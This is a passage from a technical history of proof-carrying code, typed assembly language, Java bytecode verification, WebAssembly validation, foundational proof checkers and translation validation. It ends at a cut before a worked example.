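Java made the size of proofs a serious problem. Necula (2001) observed in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* that proofs of type safety can be very large even though they contain little mathematics. A complete proof has to spell out every step, though most are routine. In *A Scalable Architecture for Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Necula attributes the poor scalability of earlier systems to the size of explicit proofs.

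Much of the bulk is repetition. In LF, the language in which Necula and Lee wrote their proofs, the rule that joins two proofs with "and" takes the two formulas as well as their proofs. If *p*, *q* and *r* are proofs of the formulas *P*, *Q* and *R*, the full proof of "(*P* and *Q*) and *R*" is:

```
and_i (P and Q) R (and_i P Q p q) r
```

The formulas *P* and *Q* each appear twice. If 100 formulas are joined in this way, the innermost one appears 99 times. But the checker already knows which formula the proof is supposed to establish, so it can work out the missing parts of a shorter version:

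```
and_i _ _ (and_i _ _ p q) r
```

In 1998 Necula and Lee published an algorithm that removes the redundant parts of a proof and another that reconstructs them during checking. According to their abstract, reprinted in the *PCC Reading List* (2007) for a university course, this can reduce proofs from several megabytes, which is too large to be useful, to a manageable size of tens of kilobytes. Touchstone's proofs already left out some of the redundant parts but were still 2.5 times as large as the code. General-purpose compression halved their size.

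Necula and Shree Rahul then replaced the proof with a string of bits supplied by the producer, called an oracle string. The host runs a simple prover that works backwards from the formula to be proved. At each step, the prover looks for rules in the safety policy that could yield the current goal. When several rules fit, it uses the next few bits of the oracle string to choose one instead of searching among them.

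Suppose the goal is saferd(a0 + 4 × t0) and four rules could apply, one for array elements and three for other kinds of memory. Two bits select the array rule. The prover then has new goals, such as t0 < a1, and continues in the same way. If only one rule fits a goal, the step needs no bits. A proof with 100 two-way choices therefore needs 100 bits, or 13 bytes, while a prover without guidance might have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

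The host has to trust the prover, which takes the place of the proof checker, but not the oracle string. The prover applies only the policy's rules, so bad bits in the string can stop it from finding a proof but can't lead it to a false conclusion.

Necula reported that, for machine code compiled from Java, the strings were 15% the size of the code and less than a tenth the size of the corresponding proofs. With this and other changes, the system could handle Java programs of up to 100,000 lines.

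These figures are hard to reconcile with those from the year before. If the strings were 15% of the size of the code and less than a tenth of the size of the proofs, the proofs were more than 1.5 times the size of the code. Yet Colby and colleagues had reported that Special J's proofs were 10% to 40% of the size of the code, and expected the new technique to reduce this to between 5% and 10%. They may have measured different programs, or proofs in a more compact form. In both sets of figures, the certificate had become smaller than the program it came with.

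Large proofs were therefore no longer an obvious barrier to using the system. In 2000 Colby and colleagues planned to release it to the public and to extend the policy to cover limits on running time and memory. The following year Necula thanked six people at Cedilla for building the compiler, and in 2005 he announced a lecture series in which he would demonstrate a complete system for Java. There is little public information about whether the release took place, whether anyone outside the project used Special J, or what became of Cedilla.

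## Types as certificates: typed assembly language, Java bytecode and WebAssembly

Touchstone and Special J used the types in a source program to help an automatic prover build a logical proof. If the safety policy requires only type safety, the types themselves can be the certificate. The producer annotates the machine code with types, and the host type-checks it. In the textbook chapter *Typed Assembly Language*, Morrisett points out that programmers already do the hard part of the proof when they write in a typed language and revise the program until the compiler accepts it, which is a form of interactive theorem proving. Translating that proof along with the program is usually much easier than proving the finished machine code safe.

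Morrisett, Walker, Crary and Glew worked out the method in *From system F to typed assembly language* (1999). Ordinary assembly language has only one type of value, a word-sized pattern of bits, and any operation can use any pattern. Perconti explains in the lecture notes *From System F to Typed Assembly Language* that the typed version distinguishes integers, code labels and pointers to data, and allows only the operations that suit each.

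### A typed loop

Morrisett's chapter starts with a very small language, TAL-0, whose types guarantee only that a program jumps to labelled entry points. Other protections depend on this, because a program that could jump anywhere could skip a run-time check. The program below multiplies r1 by r2, leaves the result in r3 and returns to the address in r4:

```
prod: r3 := 0
      jump loop
loop: if r1 jump done      leave the loop if r1 = 0
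      r3 := r2 + r3
      r1 := r1 + (-1)
      jump loop
done: jump r4
```

The certificate gives each label a type, which lists what every register must contain when execution arrives there. Here all three labels have the same type, Γ: r1, r2 and r3 contain integers, and r4 contains the address of code that expects integers in r1, r2 and r3. The checker needs four rules:

- **Assignment** gives the target register the type of the new value.
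- **Addition** requires two integers and produces an integer.
- **A conditional jump** requires an integer to test, and a destination whose label type matches the current registers.
- **A jump** requires a code address whose label type matches the current registers.

The checker assumes Γ when it checks the code at `loop`. The first instruction passes because it tests r1, an integer, and `done` requires Γ. The two additions take integers and produce integers, so Γ still holds at the final jump, as `loop` requires. The label type therefore works as a loop invariant, which the checker assumes at the top of the loop and confirms at the bottom.

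If the programmer changes the last line of the program to `jump r1`, the checker rejects the program because the jump rule needs a code address and r1 contains an integer. Different label types would not help, because the loop does arithmetic on r1. If the programmer instead changes −1 to 1 in the loop, every type stays the same and the checker accepts the program, although it no longer multiplies correctly.

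When the program executes `jump r4`, r4 still contains the return address. The type of r4 would therefore have to describe code that requires r4 to contain the address of code with the same requirement, and so on forever. Morrisett avoids this with a type variable α, which lets the code at the return address accept a value of any type α in r4.

Type variables can also enforce rules about how procedures treat registers. Suppose a procedure's type says that r5 contains a value of an unknown type α on entry and must contain a value of type α on return. The procedure cannot create such a value, so it may use r5 in the meantime but has to restore the original value before returning.

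### Why well-typed code never gets stuck

Like Necula and Lee, Morrisett defines safety with an abstract machine that stops when a program does something forbidden. The TAL-0 machine's state consists of the labelled code in memory (the heap), the contents of the registers, and the instructions left to execute before the next jump. The machine keeps labels separate from integers, so it has no next state when it reaches an instruction such as `jump 42`.

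By the soundness theorem, a machine in a well-typed state can always take another step, and the new state is also well-typed. By induction, the machine never gets stuck. The proof is by cases on the kind of instruction. For a jump, the typing rule requires the operand to have a code type. Only labels have code types, and the heap contains code of the right type at every label, so the machine can continue at the operand's label.

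The producer only has to annotate enough labels with types to break each loop, plus any labels that the program puts in registers. The checker can work out the remaining types. Necula's 1997 system likewise required an invariant at the target of every backward jump.

Memory is harder to type than registers, because two registers can point to the same cell. Suppose that r1 and r2 both point to cells containing code addresses:

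```
r3 := 0
Mem[r1] := r3
r4 := Mem[r2]
jump r4
```

The program is safe unless the two cells are the same, in which case it jumps to 0. No checker can always tell whether they are the same, so Morrisett uses two kinds of pointer. A program may copy a *shared* pointer freely, but may not change the type of the data behind it. It may change the type of the data behind a *unique* pointer, but may not copy the pointer. A new object starts with a unique pointer, so the program can fill in its fields before sharing it. If the pointers in the example are shared, the checker rejects the program at its second line.

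### Carrying types through a compiler

A type-preserving compiler translates the types at each stage along with the code. The compiler in the 1999 paper starts from a variant of System F, a small functional language with type variables, and makes five translations:

1. Conversion to continuation-passing style turns each function's return into an explicit call to code supplied by the caller, which removes the need for a stack.
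2. Closure conversion packages each function with the outside variables it uses.
3. Hoisting moves all functions to the top level of the program.
4. Allocation spells out how the program creates data in memory.
5. Code generation produces typed assembly code.

TAL was an idealised language. In 1999 *TALx86*, by Morrisett, Crary and colleagues, described a version for Intel processors and a compiler for Popcorn, a safe language based on C but without casts or pointer arithmetic. TALx86 also has types for the stack. A function's type can describe the function's arguments and use a variable for the rest of the stack, whatever its length. The function then cannot read or alter its caller's data, for the same reason that the procedure above could not replace the value in r5.

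Arrays were the most complicated part of TALx86. It combines each array access with its bounds check in a single macro instruction, so an optimiser cannot remove the check even when it is unnecessary. Touchstone could remove such checks because its certificates were proofs about arithmetic. Morrisett and colleagues planned to add arithmetic to their types. *A Dependently Typed Assembly Language* (Xi and Harper, 2001) presented a design that did so and let an optimiser remove bounds checks.

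TALx86 doesn't track which registers point to the same object, so it also rejects some harmless code. If a program copies a new object's address to a second register, writes a field through the first register and reads it through the second, the checker still treats the field as uninitialised. The host also has to trust a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, and a small library for tasks such as input and output. Hawblitzel, Huang and colleagues later designed a type system that could check a simple copying collector too (*A Garbage-Collecting Typed Assembly Language*).

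### A large compiler at Microsoft

Microsoft tested the method on a much larger scale with its Bartok compiler. Bartok, which translates C# and related languages into x86 code, has about 200,000 lines and more than 40 optimisations. About 30 developers used it daily, according to *Efficient Type Representation in TAL* (Chen, 2009).

Compiled object-oriented programs need more precise types than those declared in their source code. Suppose that p1 and p2 are both declared as `Point`, and that a program fetches a method from p1 but runs it on p2. If p1 actually belongs to the subclass `Point3D`, the method may read a `z` field that p2 doesn't have. This danger doesn't arise in C# source code, where a method call is a single operation, but assembly code looks up the method and calls it in separate steps. Bartok therefore gives p1 the type "an object of some class α, where α is a subclass of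 `Point`", and p1's methods accept only objects of that same α. The checker treats p2's class as a separate unknown, so it rejects the call.

In *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008) compared the Bartok compiler with and without type preservation. The typed assembly code ran only 2.3% slower, but compilation took 82.8% longer. The producer bears this extra compilation time, and type checking took only about 2% of the compilation time in Chen's tests.

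The annotations were large at first. Even after Bartok stored each repeated type only once, they were more than twice the size of the program's code and data. Chen reduced them in five further steps:

| Technique, added to those above it | Annotations as a share of code and data |
|---|---|
| Store repeated types once | 230% |
| Describe methods by their parameters and results, and reconstruct the stack layout later | 101% |
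| Leave out types that the checker can compute from the preceding code | 96% |
| Avoid repeating information about classes | 86% |
| Leave out types for the parts of standard data structures | 64% |
| Store small integers in fewer bytes | 36% |

The host doesn't have to trust the software that unpacks these types, because the type checker checks the unpacked types against the code, and wrongly unpacked types won't match. Chen's figure for TALx86 is about 50%, but as a share of the object code.

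Bartok's protection was incomplete, however. It didn't compile the libraries with type preservation, and the linker discarded the annotations, so nothing checked that separately compiled parts had consistent definitions of the classes they shared.

Adding type preservation also required changes to about 19,000 lines of the compiler. Tate, Chen and Hawblitzel (2010), in *Inferable Object-Oriented Typed Assembly Language*, suggested leaving most of the compiler unchanged and inferring the types from the finished assembly code. The compiler then has to keep only information such as method signatures and the layout of objects. This reduced the changes from nearly 10% of the compiler to 2.5%, and the annotations to 17% of the size of the code and data. Their prototype inferred complete types for 98% of the functions in its C# benchmarks. They had to restrict the use of type variables to guarantee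 that inference finishes.

### How Java inferred types

Java brought type checking of untrusted compiled code to ordinary users. Its bytecode runs on an abstract machine with numbered registers and a stack for intermediate results. Most instructions work only on particular types. For example, `iadd` requires two integers on top of the stack and replaces them with their sum.

As Leroy explains in *Java bytecode verification*, the verifier must establish that:

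- every instruction gets arguments of the right types;
- the stack never overflows or runs out of values;
- execution stays inside the method and never lands in the middle of an instruction;
- the program never reads an uninitialised register or uses an object before initialising it.

The virtual machine still checks array bounds and null pointers while the program runs. It also has to control how applets, the small Java programs in web pages, use the system's libraries. Leroy notes that most known attacks by applets exploited bugs in those libraries without violating type safety.

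Sun's original verifier, designed by Gosling and Yellin, had to infer the types inside each method. It stepped through the instructions, tracking types instead of values. Where two paths met, it combined their types into the most specific type that covered both. If a register contained an object of class D on one path and class E on the other, and both classes extended C, the verifier recorded C. If the types had nothing in common, it marked the register as unusable.

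Loops could force the verifier to repeat work. Klein and Nipkow (2001), in *Verified lightweight bytecode verification*, give a five-instruction example. Class B is a subclass of A, and every A object has a field F of type A. At the start, register 0 contains a B object and register 1 an integer. Each cell below shows the stack, then registers 0 and 1, just before the instruction:

| | Instruction | First pass | Second pass |
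|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | push register 0 | empty; B, integer | |
| 1 | pop into register 1 | B; B, integer | A; B, unusable |
| 2 | push register 0 | empty; B, B | empty; B, A |
| 3 | replace object with its field F | B; B, B | B; B, A |
| 4 | go to 1 | A; B, B | A; B, A |

On the first pass, the verifier reaches instruction 1 from instruction 0 with a B object on the stack. At instruction 4 it finds a second path to instruction 1, with an A object on the stack. It weakens the stack entry's type from B to A, and it marks register 1 as unusable because one path leaves an integer there and the other an object. The types it computed for the rest of the loop may now be wrong, so it goes through the loop again. The second pass changes nothing further at instruction 1, and the verifier stops.

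### Stack maps

A stack map supplies the missing types in advance. For this method, the producer adds one entry, which says that at instruction 1 the stack contains an A object, register 0 contains a B object and register 1 is unusable. The checker then goes through the code once:

1. After instruction 0, the stack contains a B object, which counts as an A object. Register 0 matches, and register 1 may contain anything. The entry therefore fits.
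2. From instruction 1 onwards, the checker uses the types in the entry and obtains the second-pass column of the table directly.
3. At instruction 4, the stack contains an A object and register 0 a B object, so the entry fits again.

The checker never has to revise a type, because the entry already allows for both paths. It also checks the entry. If the producer claimed that the stack contained a B object at instruction 1, the check would fail because the stack contains an A object when instruction 4 jumps there.

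Supplied types also avoid a difficulty with Java's interfaces. Two classes can both implement interfaces I and J, neither a subtype of the other, so no single most specific type covers both classes. A verifier that infers types has to track sets of types or add artificial ones. A checker with a stack map only has to test whether each incoming type fits the declared one. The producer has to choose suitable declarations, and *Computing stack maps with interfaces* (Besson, Jensen and Turpin, 2008) studies this task.

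Inspired by proof-carrying code, Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed lightweight verification with such annotations in 1998 so that devices such as smart cards could run the check. According to Leroy, a typical Java card had 1 or 2 kilobytes of working memory and a processor about 1,000 times slower than a personal computer's. An inferring verifier repeatedly updates its table of types, and this table was too large for the card's working memory. The card's permanent memory had more room but was slow to write and wore out with use. A stack map doesn't change during the check, so the device can keep it in permanent memory.

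The gain in speed was modest, because the old method usually examined each instruction no more than twice. The certificates were also fairly large, about half the size of the code. Eva Rose later made them smaller by leaving out types that the checker could compute during its single pass, though this used more working memory.

Leroy describes another design for Java cards that needs almost no extra data. Software outside the card rewrites the program so that each register keeps one type throughout a method and the stack is empty at every branch. A simple verifier on the card can then check the program in very little memory. The rewriting makes the code less than 2% larger, and the card's safety doesn't depend on the rewriting software being correct.

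Klein notes that Sun adopted the Roses' method, under the name preverification, in the KVM, its virtual machine for small devices. Klein and Nipkow used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that their version accepts only well-typed programs, and that every well-typed program has a certificate it accepts. In *Verified Bytecode Verification and Type-Certifying Compilation* (2003), Klein and Strecker described a compiler for a subset of Java that emitted the certificates itself, and they proved that its output was always well-typed. They knew of no other Java compiler that did this.

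Java 6 brought stack maps to the standard virtual machine in 2006. Its class files, which contain the bytecode, have version number 50.0. If a version 50.0 file fails the check, the virtual machine may fall back on the old method and infer the types. OpenJDK (2022) proposed to tighten the corner cases of this rule. Java 7 removed the fallback for newer files in 2011. Java's standard compiler now routinely produces stack maps, so most Java developers use a certifying compiler, though its certificates cover only the bytecode. Virtual machines that accept older files still need the verifier that infers types.

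Most virtual machines then use a just-in-time compiler, which translates the bytecode into machine code as the program runs. The stack maps don't describe this machine code, so the host still has to trust the compiler. Special J and TALx86 avoided this problem because the host checked the machine code itself, but the producer had to compile a separate version for each kind of processor.

### WebAssembly

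WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for running fast code in web browsers. Developers can compile programs in C and many other languages to it. Like Java bytecode, it uses a stack, and a host validates each program by checking its types before running it. But its designers made the language so regular that it needs no separate stack map. Consider a branch that chooses between two numbers:

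```
local.get 0
if (result i32)
  i32.const 10
else
  i32.const 20
end
```

The annotation `(result i32)` means that the whole construct leaves one 32-bit integer on the stack. The validator checks that each arm does this, then continues after `end` assuming a 32-bit integer is on the stack. It never has to combine the types from the two arms. If the second arm pushed a 64-bit integer, or nothing, the validator would reject the program.

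Loops work similarly. A jump can go only to the end of a block or the start of a loop that contains it, and each block and loop declares its type. Each local variable has one declared type throughout its function, while a Java register can contain an integer at one point and an object at another. The example from Klein and Nipkow would therefore need separate variables for the integer and the object. Leroy's Java Card verifier has similar restrictions, but in WebAssembly they are part of the language, so every compiler that targets it has to follow them.

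Validation makes later compilation simpler and safer. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Software fault isolation* explain that the number of values on the stack is always known at compile time, so the compiler can calculate the location of each local variable. A function may overwrite its arguments, which count as local variables. If a caller could supply too few, the function might overwrite a return address instead, so the validator also checks the types of function calls.

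Ordinary memory accesses still need protection at run time, because their addresses depend on the program's data. The compiler can insert a bounds check before each access. With 32-bit addresses, it can instead reserve 8 gigabytes of addresses, enough for any address plus the largest fixed offset, and let the processor stop any access to the unused part. Neither method prevents a C program from overwriting its own data inside the memory the host gave it.

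The compiler runs after validation, so the host has to trust it. In one bug that MIT CSAIL describes, a compiler ran out of registers, saved a 32-bit address on the stack and restored it incorrectly. The address 0x80000000 became 0xffffffff80000000, which the processor treats as a negative number. The program could then reach 2 gigabytes below the start of its own memory, although the WebAssembly code was valid. Checking the compiler's machine code would guard against such errors.

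All the major browsers support WebAssembly, and Adobe Photoshop, Figma and Google Earth use it for their web versions. Fastly and Cloudflare use it to run customers' code on their servers. Version 3.0 of the standard, released in September 2025, added 64-bit addresses and garbage-collected objects.

### What types can and cannot express

A type system can express only the kinds of facts its designer chose to include. TALx86 can express that two registers contain the same number, which it uses to match an array with its length, but not that *x* + *y* = *n*, the invariant that made the array loop in the first section safe without run-time checks. Xi and Harper's types can express some arithmetic facts, but each such extension makes the type checker more complicated.

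The difference is larger for policies that have little to do with a programming language's types. In Necula and Lee's kernel table, one line of the precondition was enough to make write permission depend on the tag. A type system without a suitable construct would need a new kind of type, new rules for using it and a new soundness proof. A designer who expects many different policies therefore has good reason to prefer a general logic.

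If type safety is enough, however, types have two practical advantages. The compiler can obtain them from the source program without a theorem prover, and the host can check them quickly without a search. It is less clear that types make certificates smaller. Relative to program size, Bartok's annotations were much smaller than Touchstone's proofs, but the oracle strings that later replaced proofs for compiled Java programs were smaller still. Chen objects that measurements of those strings leave out the type information and class descriptions that the host also needs.

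Richer types can in principle express as much as a logic. Huang and Yallop describe an early design for an assembly language in which every well-typed program finishes and returns the value its specification requires. But someone has to write that specification and supply evidence that the program meets it, so this approach loses most of the convenience of ordinary types.

The host must also trust the typing rules. According to Morrisett and colleagues, researchers had found errors in both Java's verifier and its English specification by 1999. They argued that the design would have been considerably better if its creators had developed a formal model alongside it. Morrisett proved the rules of TAL-0 sound on paper, and suggested that a producer could also send the host a machine-checkable version of such a proof.

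## Foundational proof-carrying code and the size of the trusted base

By 2001 Necula and the designers of typed assembly language had published proofs that their typing rules were sound. But as Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, people had checked those proofs by hand, and the proofs covered simplified versions of the rules. The working systems were much bigger. Special J, the certifying compiler for Java, relied on about 150 proof rules for Java's types, according to Necula. Its verification-condition generator also turned the declared types of each function's parameters and results into preconditions and postconditions. If the generator made a mistake, the producer would prove the wrong formula and the host would check that proof. Appel thought that a machine-checked proof of the whole generator, which was 23,000 lines of C, would be daunting.

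### A false rule in Special J

One of Special J's trusted rules turned out to be false. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, called it a major security hole and reported that it had gone undetected for more than three years. The rule concerned method calls. Each Java object contains a pointer to a table of its class's methods, and compiled code uses the table like this:

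```
r1 = x.vtbl          the method table of x
r2 = r1.toString     the address of x's toString method
r2(x)                call the method on x
```

A method call is safe only if the object passed to the method has the same run-time class as the object the method came from, as League explained in *Typed compilation of objects* (2003). Bartok's types enforced this condition, but Special J's types recorded only the declared class. If a program declared both x and y as `Object`, Special J's rules let it fetch a method from x and call it on y.

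League shows how an attacker could use this. Suppose x is an instance of a class `Ref`, whose field `vec` is an array of bytes and whose `toString` method writes 42 into `vec[13]`. Suppose y is an instance of a class `Int`, which has an integer in the position where `Ref` has `vec`. The attacker changes the last line to `r2(y)`. The method then treats y's integer, which the attacker can choose, as the address of an array and writes 42 near that address. The bounds check gives little protection, because the code reads the array's length from the same false address.

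The attacker could attach a valid proof to this program. The proof has to show that r2 contains a method for objects of class `Object` and that y is such an object, and both followed from Special J's rules. The proof checker would accept the proof because every step applied those rules correctly. An honest Java compiler always calls the method on x itself, so compiling ordinary programs would not have exposed the error.

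### Turning axioms into lemmas

Appel's remedy was to make the producer prove the typing rules too. The host supplies only a definition of the processor and a safety policy, both written in higher-order logic. This logic allows statements about all functions and all predicates, and with a few axioms of arithmetic it is strong enough for most of modern mathematics. Appel called the method foundational because its proofs start from the foundations of logic.

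In Appel's model, the state of the machine consists of the registers r and the memory m, each a function from numbers to numbers. An instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it, which we can write as r′ and m′. Consider an instruction that loads the word at address r(j) + c into register i. Its definition has four parts:

- r′(i) = m(r(j) + c)
- readable(r(j) + c)
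- r′(x) = r(x) for every x other than i
- m′ = m

The second part comes from the safety policy, which might define readable(x) as 0 ≤ x < 1000. If the address isn't readable, no next state satisfies the definition, so the machine is stuck, as in Necula and Lee's abstract machine. Another definition decodes the numbers in memory into instructions, so the host doesn't have to trust an assembler. The model can also leave out instructions, which the policy then treats as illegal. This may limit the code a compiler can generate, but it cannot make an unsafe program pass.

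A state is safe if every state that the machine can reach from it has a next state. A program, which is just a list of numbers, is safe if starting it always gives a safe state, wherever in memory the host loads it. For a program with four instructions, the producer has to prove a theorem such as:

```
safe (8420 ; 2837 ; 2938 ; 2384 ; nil)
```

The host no longer needs a verification-condition generator. A producer can still work backwards through the program, as the generator did, but must prove that this reasoning is valid.

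The rule for reading a pair shows how an axiom becomes a lemma. Suppose that v is the address of a pair whose fields have types τ₁ and τ₂. Necula's 1997 system had an axiom that the words at v and v + 1 are readable and contain values of types τ₁ and τ₂. Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, instead defined a type as a test on a memory and a value. The test for a pair is:

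```
pair(τ₁, τ₂)(m)(v)  =  readable(v)  and  readable(v + 1)
                       and  τ₁(m)(m(v))  and  τ₂(m)(m(v + 1))
```

The test for an integer accepts every word, since any pattern of bits can serve as an integer. If addresses 108 and 109 are readable and contain 5 and 7, then 108 passes the test for a pair of integers. Necula's rule now follows from the definition, because any v that passes the test has all four properties. The producer sends this short argument as a lemma, and the checker verifies it like any other part of the proof.

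Suppose someone mistypes v + 1 as v + 2 in the rule. The checker accepts the mistake if the rule is an axiom, and programs can then read past the end of a pair. But if the rule is a lemma, its proof fails because the definition guarantees nothing about the word at v + 2. A proof of Special J's false rule would also fail, since it would have to show that the `toString` method of `Ref` is safe on every object.

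The host does not have to trust the definitions of types, such as pairs. The theorem about the program mentions only machine instructions and readable or writable addresses, so a bad definition can stop the producer from finding a proof but cannot make a false theorem provable. Producers can therefore invent their own type systems. Appel and Felty saw this as a major advantage, because a policy with built-in typing rules in effect forces everyone to use one programming language and one compiler.

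### Recursive types and mutable memory

Defining types as tests becomes harder when a program creates data. Each store instruction changes the memory, so a fact about a pair in the old memory might be false in the new one. Appel and Felty added the set of allocated addresses to each test and required values to keep their types when the program writes outside that set. A program can then fill in a new object without affecting the types of existing ones. But this works only if the program never changes existing data, which rules out most Java programs.

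Some recursive types caused a deeper problem. Let P be the type of functions that take a P and return an integer. To test whether a function belongs to P, we need to know whether it is safe on every argument in P, but P is what we are trying to define. Objects have this kind of type because their methods take objects of the same class as arguments, so Appel considered the problem essential to object-oriented programming.

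Appel and McAllester solved it with step-indexing, which adds a number k to the test. A value belongs to a type at level k if no program that runs for fewer than k instructions can tell the difference between it and a genuine member. For the type P, the definition becomes:

> A function f belongs to P at level k if, for every j < k and every argument that belongs to P at level j, the result of calling f on that argument behaves like an integer for j steps.

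The definition for level k uses only lower levels, so it is no longer circular. There are no levels below 0, so every function belongs to P at level 0. Level 0 determines level 1, the two together determine level 2, and so on. If a function belongs to P at every level, it is safe to use as a P for any number of steps, because a program that goes wrong does so after finitely many steps.

Mutable memory led to another circular definition. If a program can overwrite existing data, the proof must record which type of value each address may hold. Appel's group replaced the set of allocated addresses with a map from addresses to types. But a type was a test that took this map as an input, so the set of all types would have to be larger than itself. The problem stumped them for more than a year. Appel writes that checking proofs by machine before submitting papers had "saved us from some embarrassment"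 on this problem.

Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* project page credits Ahmed, Appel and Virga with extending the method to mutable data in 2002. Step-indexing also resolves this circularity, because a program needs at least one instruction to read a value from memory. A type at level k can therefore rely on a map whose types are accurate only for lower levels.

Another way to prove typing rules sound is to follow the program step by step and show that each instruction keeps the program well typed, as Morrisett did on paper. Appel had avoided this method because the proof would have to represent types and typing derivations as mathematical objects inside the logic. *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* later used it instead of elaborate models of types.

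### How small the trusted part became

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest useful checker for this method. It checked proofs about machine code for the Sparc, a processor used in workstations. The host had to trust 2,668 lines:

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How the Sparc encodes instructions | 460 |
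| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Safety policy | 105 |
| Parser for the definitions above | 428 |
| Type checker for proofs | 167 |
| Rest of the C program | 208 |

The description of the processor makes up more than half of the total, and the code that checks proofs is only 167 lines long. Appel and colleagues kept the program small by calling no library functions and making only two requests to the operating system, one to read the input and one to quit. They added 55 lines to handle simple arithmetic such as 456 + 25 = 481, because writing out every such fact as an axiom would have taken millions of lines.

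One estimate puts the trusted part of Special J at 36,000 lines and those of ordinary Java virtual machines at 50,000 to 200,000. These figures include a basic runtime system. Special J also enforced Java's typing rules, while the Princeton policy covered only illegal instructions and access to memory outside a given range. A fairer comparison, without the runtime system, counts about 25,000 lines for Special J's verification-condition generator, rules and proof checker, which is still more than nine times the size of the Princeton system.

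Early web browsers that ran Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J's 36,000 lines would contain 12 such bugs and the Princeton system about one. This is only a rough guide, since the rate may be quite different for other kinds of software.

A small checker is also easier to inspect. A malicious C compiler could insert a back door into it, but the compiled checker has only about 3,900 instructions, so a patient person could compare them with the source code. Appel and colleagues could also check the same proofs with Twelf, the larger proof system in which they had developed them. This would not catch a mistake in the policy or in the description of the Sparc, because both checkers take these as given. To catch mistakes in the description, the team suggested turning it into a simulator and comparing its behaviour with that of a real chip.

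### The cost of foundational proofs

The method moved a great deal of work from the trusted software into the proofs. By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proof, and the mutable-memory problem was still unsolved. The project ran from 1999 to 2005, and by the end it had a compiler from Standard ML to Sparc machine code, a typed assembly language for the compiler's output, and a proof in Twelf that the typing rules were sound. *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) is about joining these parts.

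The proofs were also large. Appel and colleagues tested their checker on a collection of lemmas for use in later proofs about Sparc programs. The collection was 287,285 lines long when written out in full, and type-checking it took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz computer. Necula and Lee's checker had validated each packet filter in less than 3 milliseconds, but users had to trust the rules of its policy. Appel and colleagues had also rejected Necula's techniques for compressing proofs, because a checker that filled in missing steps would have been more complicated.

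They planned to avoid repeating this work for each program. The producer would first send the typing rules with their proofs, about a thousand rules for a full-scale system. After checking them, the host could use the rules on many programs, each sent with only a typed version of its code. A preliminary version of this extension added 366 lines of C, bringing the trusted total to just over 3,000. The demanding proofs would then be needed only once for each type system, and checking an individual program would be much like checking typed assembly language.

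In *A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (2002), Schneck and Necula proposed a compromise that kept the verification-condition generator but required a formal proof that each typing rule was sound. This also lets producers supply their own rules. In Special J, the rules made up only 700 of the roughly 25,000 lines in the generator, rules and checker, so proving them would have reduced the trusted part by less than 3%. The proofs would have been worthwhile anyway, because those 700 lines contained the known security hole. A bug in the generator could still let an unsafe program through.

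In his textbook chapter, Necula continued to defend the larger verifier. He conceded it was somewhat less trustworthy than a foundational one, but argued that it placed a smaller burden on producers and had already handled very large programs. For a host that runs code in one language, the larger verifier seems a reasonable choice if somebody has proved the typing rules. The foundational method is easier to justify when producers use many languages, or when a single security hole would do great harm.

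### Later verification projects

Step-indexing has outlasted the project. Princeton University traces Iris and VST, two systems for proving programs correct, back to it. Juan Chen, who built the back end of the Princeton compiler, moved to Microsoft and worked on typed compilation there. In *A Simple Typed Intermediate Language for Object-Oriented Languages*, Chen and Tarditi designed a language and proved it sound. It can express the usual implementation of method calls, which Special J's rules had got wrong.

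Other projects have continued to prove facts about the code that the machine actually runs. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes machine-checked proofs that extend to the binary code of seL4, a small operating system kernel. CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, lets people verify and compile a program entirely inside a theorem prover. According to Yong Kiam Tan, this removes the need to trust a separate compiler or assembler, and people have used CakeML to build verified proof checkers. Unlike the Princeton system, seL4 and CakeML mainly serve people who want to verify their own software, rather than hosts that receive programs from strangers.

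Modern proof assistants also rely on a core that checks proofs found by other means, though few of these cores are as small as Princeton's. Floris van Doorn (2025) estimated that the core of the proof assistant Lean has about 20,000 lines. Independent checkers for Lean have 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code for displaying formulas, and are fast enough to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

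## Translation validation: checking each compilation

Translation validation compares the input and output of each compilation, regardless of how the compiler produced the output. This comparison can catch wrong answers that a certificate of type safety would miss. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in *Translation Validation* (1998). They objected to proving a compiler correct in advance because even a minor revision means redoing the proof, which tends to discourage changes to the compiler's design.

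Their design has an analyser and a small proof checker. If the analyser finds that the compiler's output implements the source correctly, it writes a proof for the checker to check. If not, it produces a counterexample, a run in which the two programs behave differently. As in proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the program that searches for the proof.

Pnueli and colleagues tried translation validation on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. All the statements in a SIGNAL program take effect together in one step, while the C program executes them one at a time. Partway through a step, the C variables don't correspond to any state of the SIGNAL program. Pnueli and colleagues therefore compared the variables once per step, at a point near the end of the C program's main loop. The analyser could find the proof automatically because this compiler always produced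 one loop with the same layout. Optimising compilers rearrange loops much more freely, so their validators need a more general method.

### What counts as a correct translation

The output *refines* the input if it does nothing that the input could not do. This is weaker than equivalence, which would be too strict because programming languages leave some choices to the compiler. In C, for example, the compiler may call either function first in `f() + g()`. Whichever order it picks, the output has fewer possible behaviours than the source.

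C also leaves some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. A program that performs an undefined operation may do anything, so a compiler can assume that this never happens. It may replace `x + 1 > x` with "true", although on most processors adding 1 to the largest integer would wrap around to a negative number and make the comparison false. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr say they check refinement because compilers often change the meaning of code, but in allowed ways.

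Refinement lets a validator check a compiler's passes separately, because if each pass's output refines its input, the final output refines the source. Refinement also ensures that any property shared by every possible run of the source holds for every run of the output.

### A worked example

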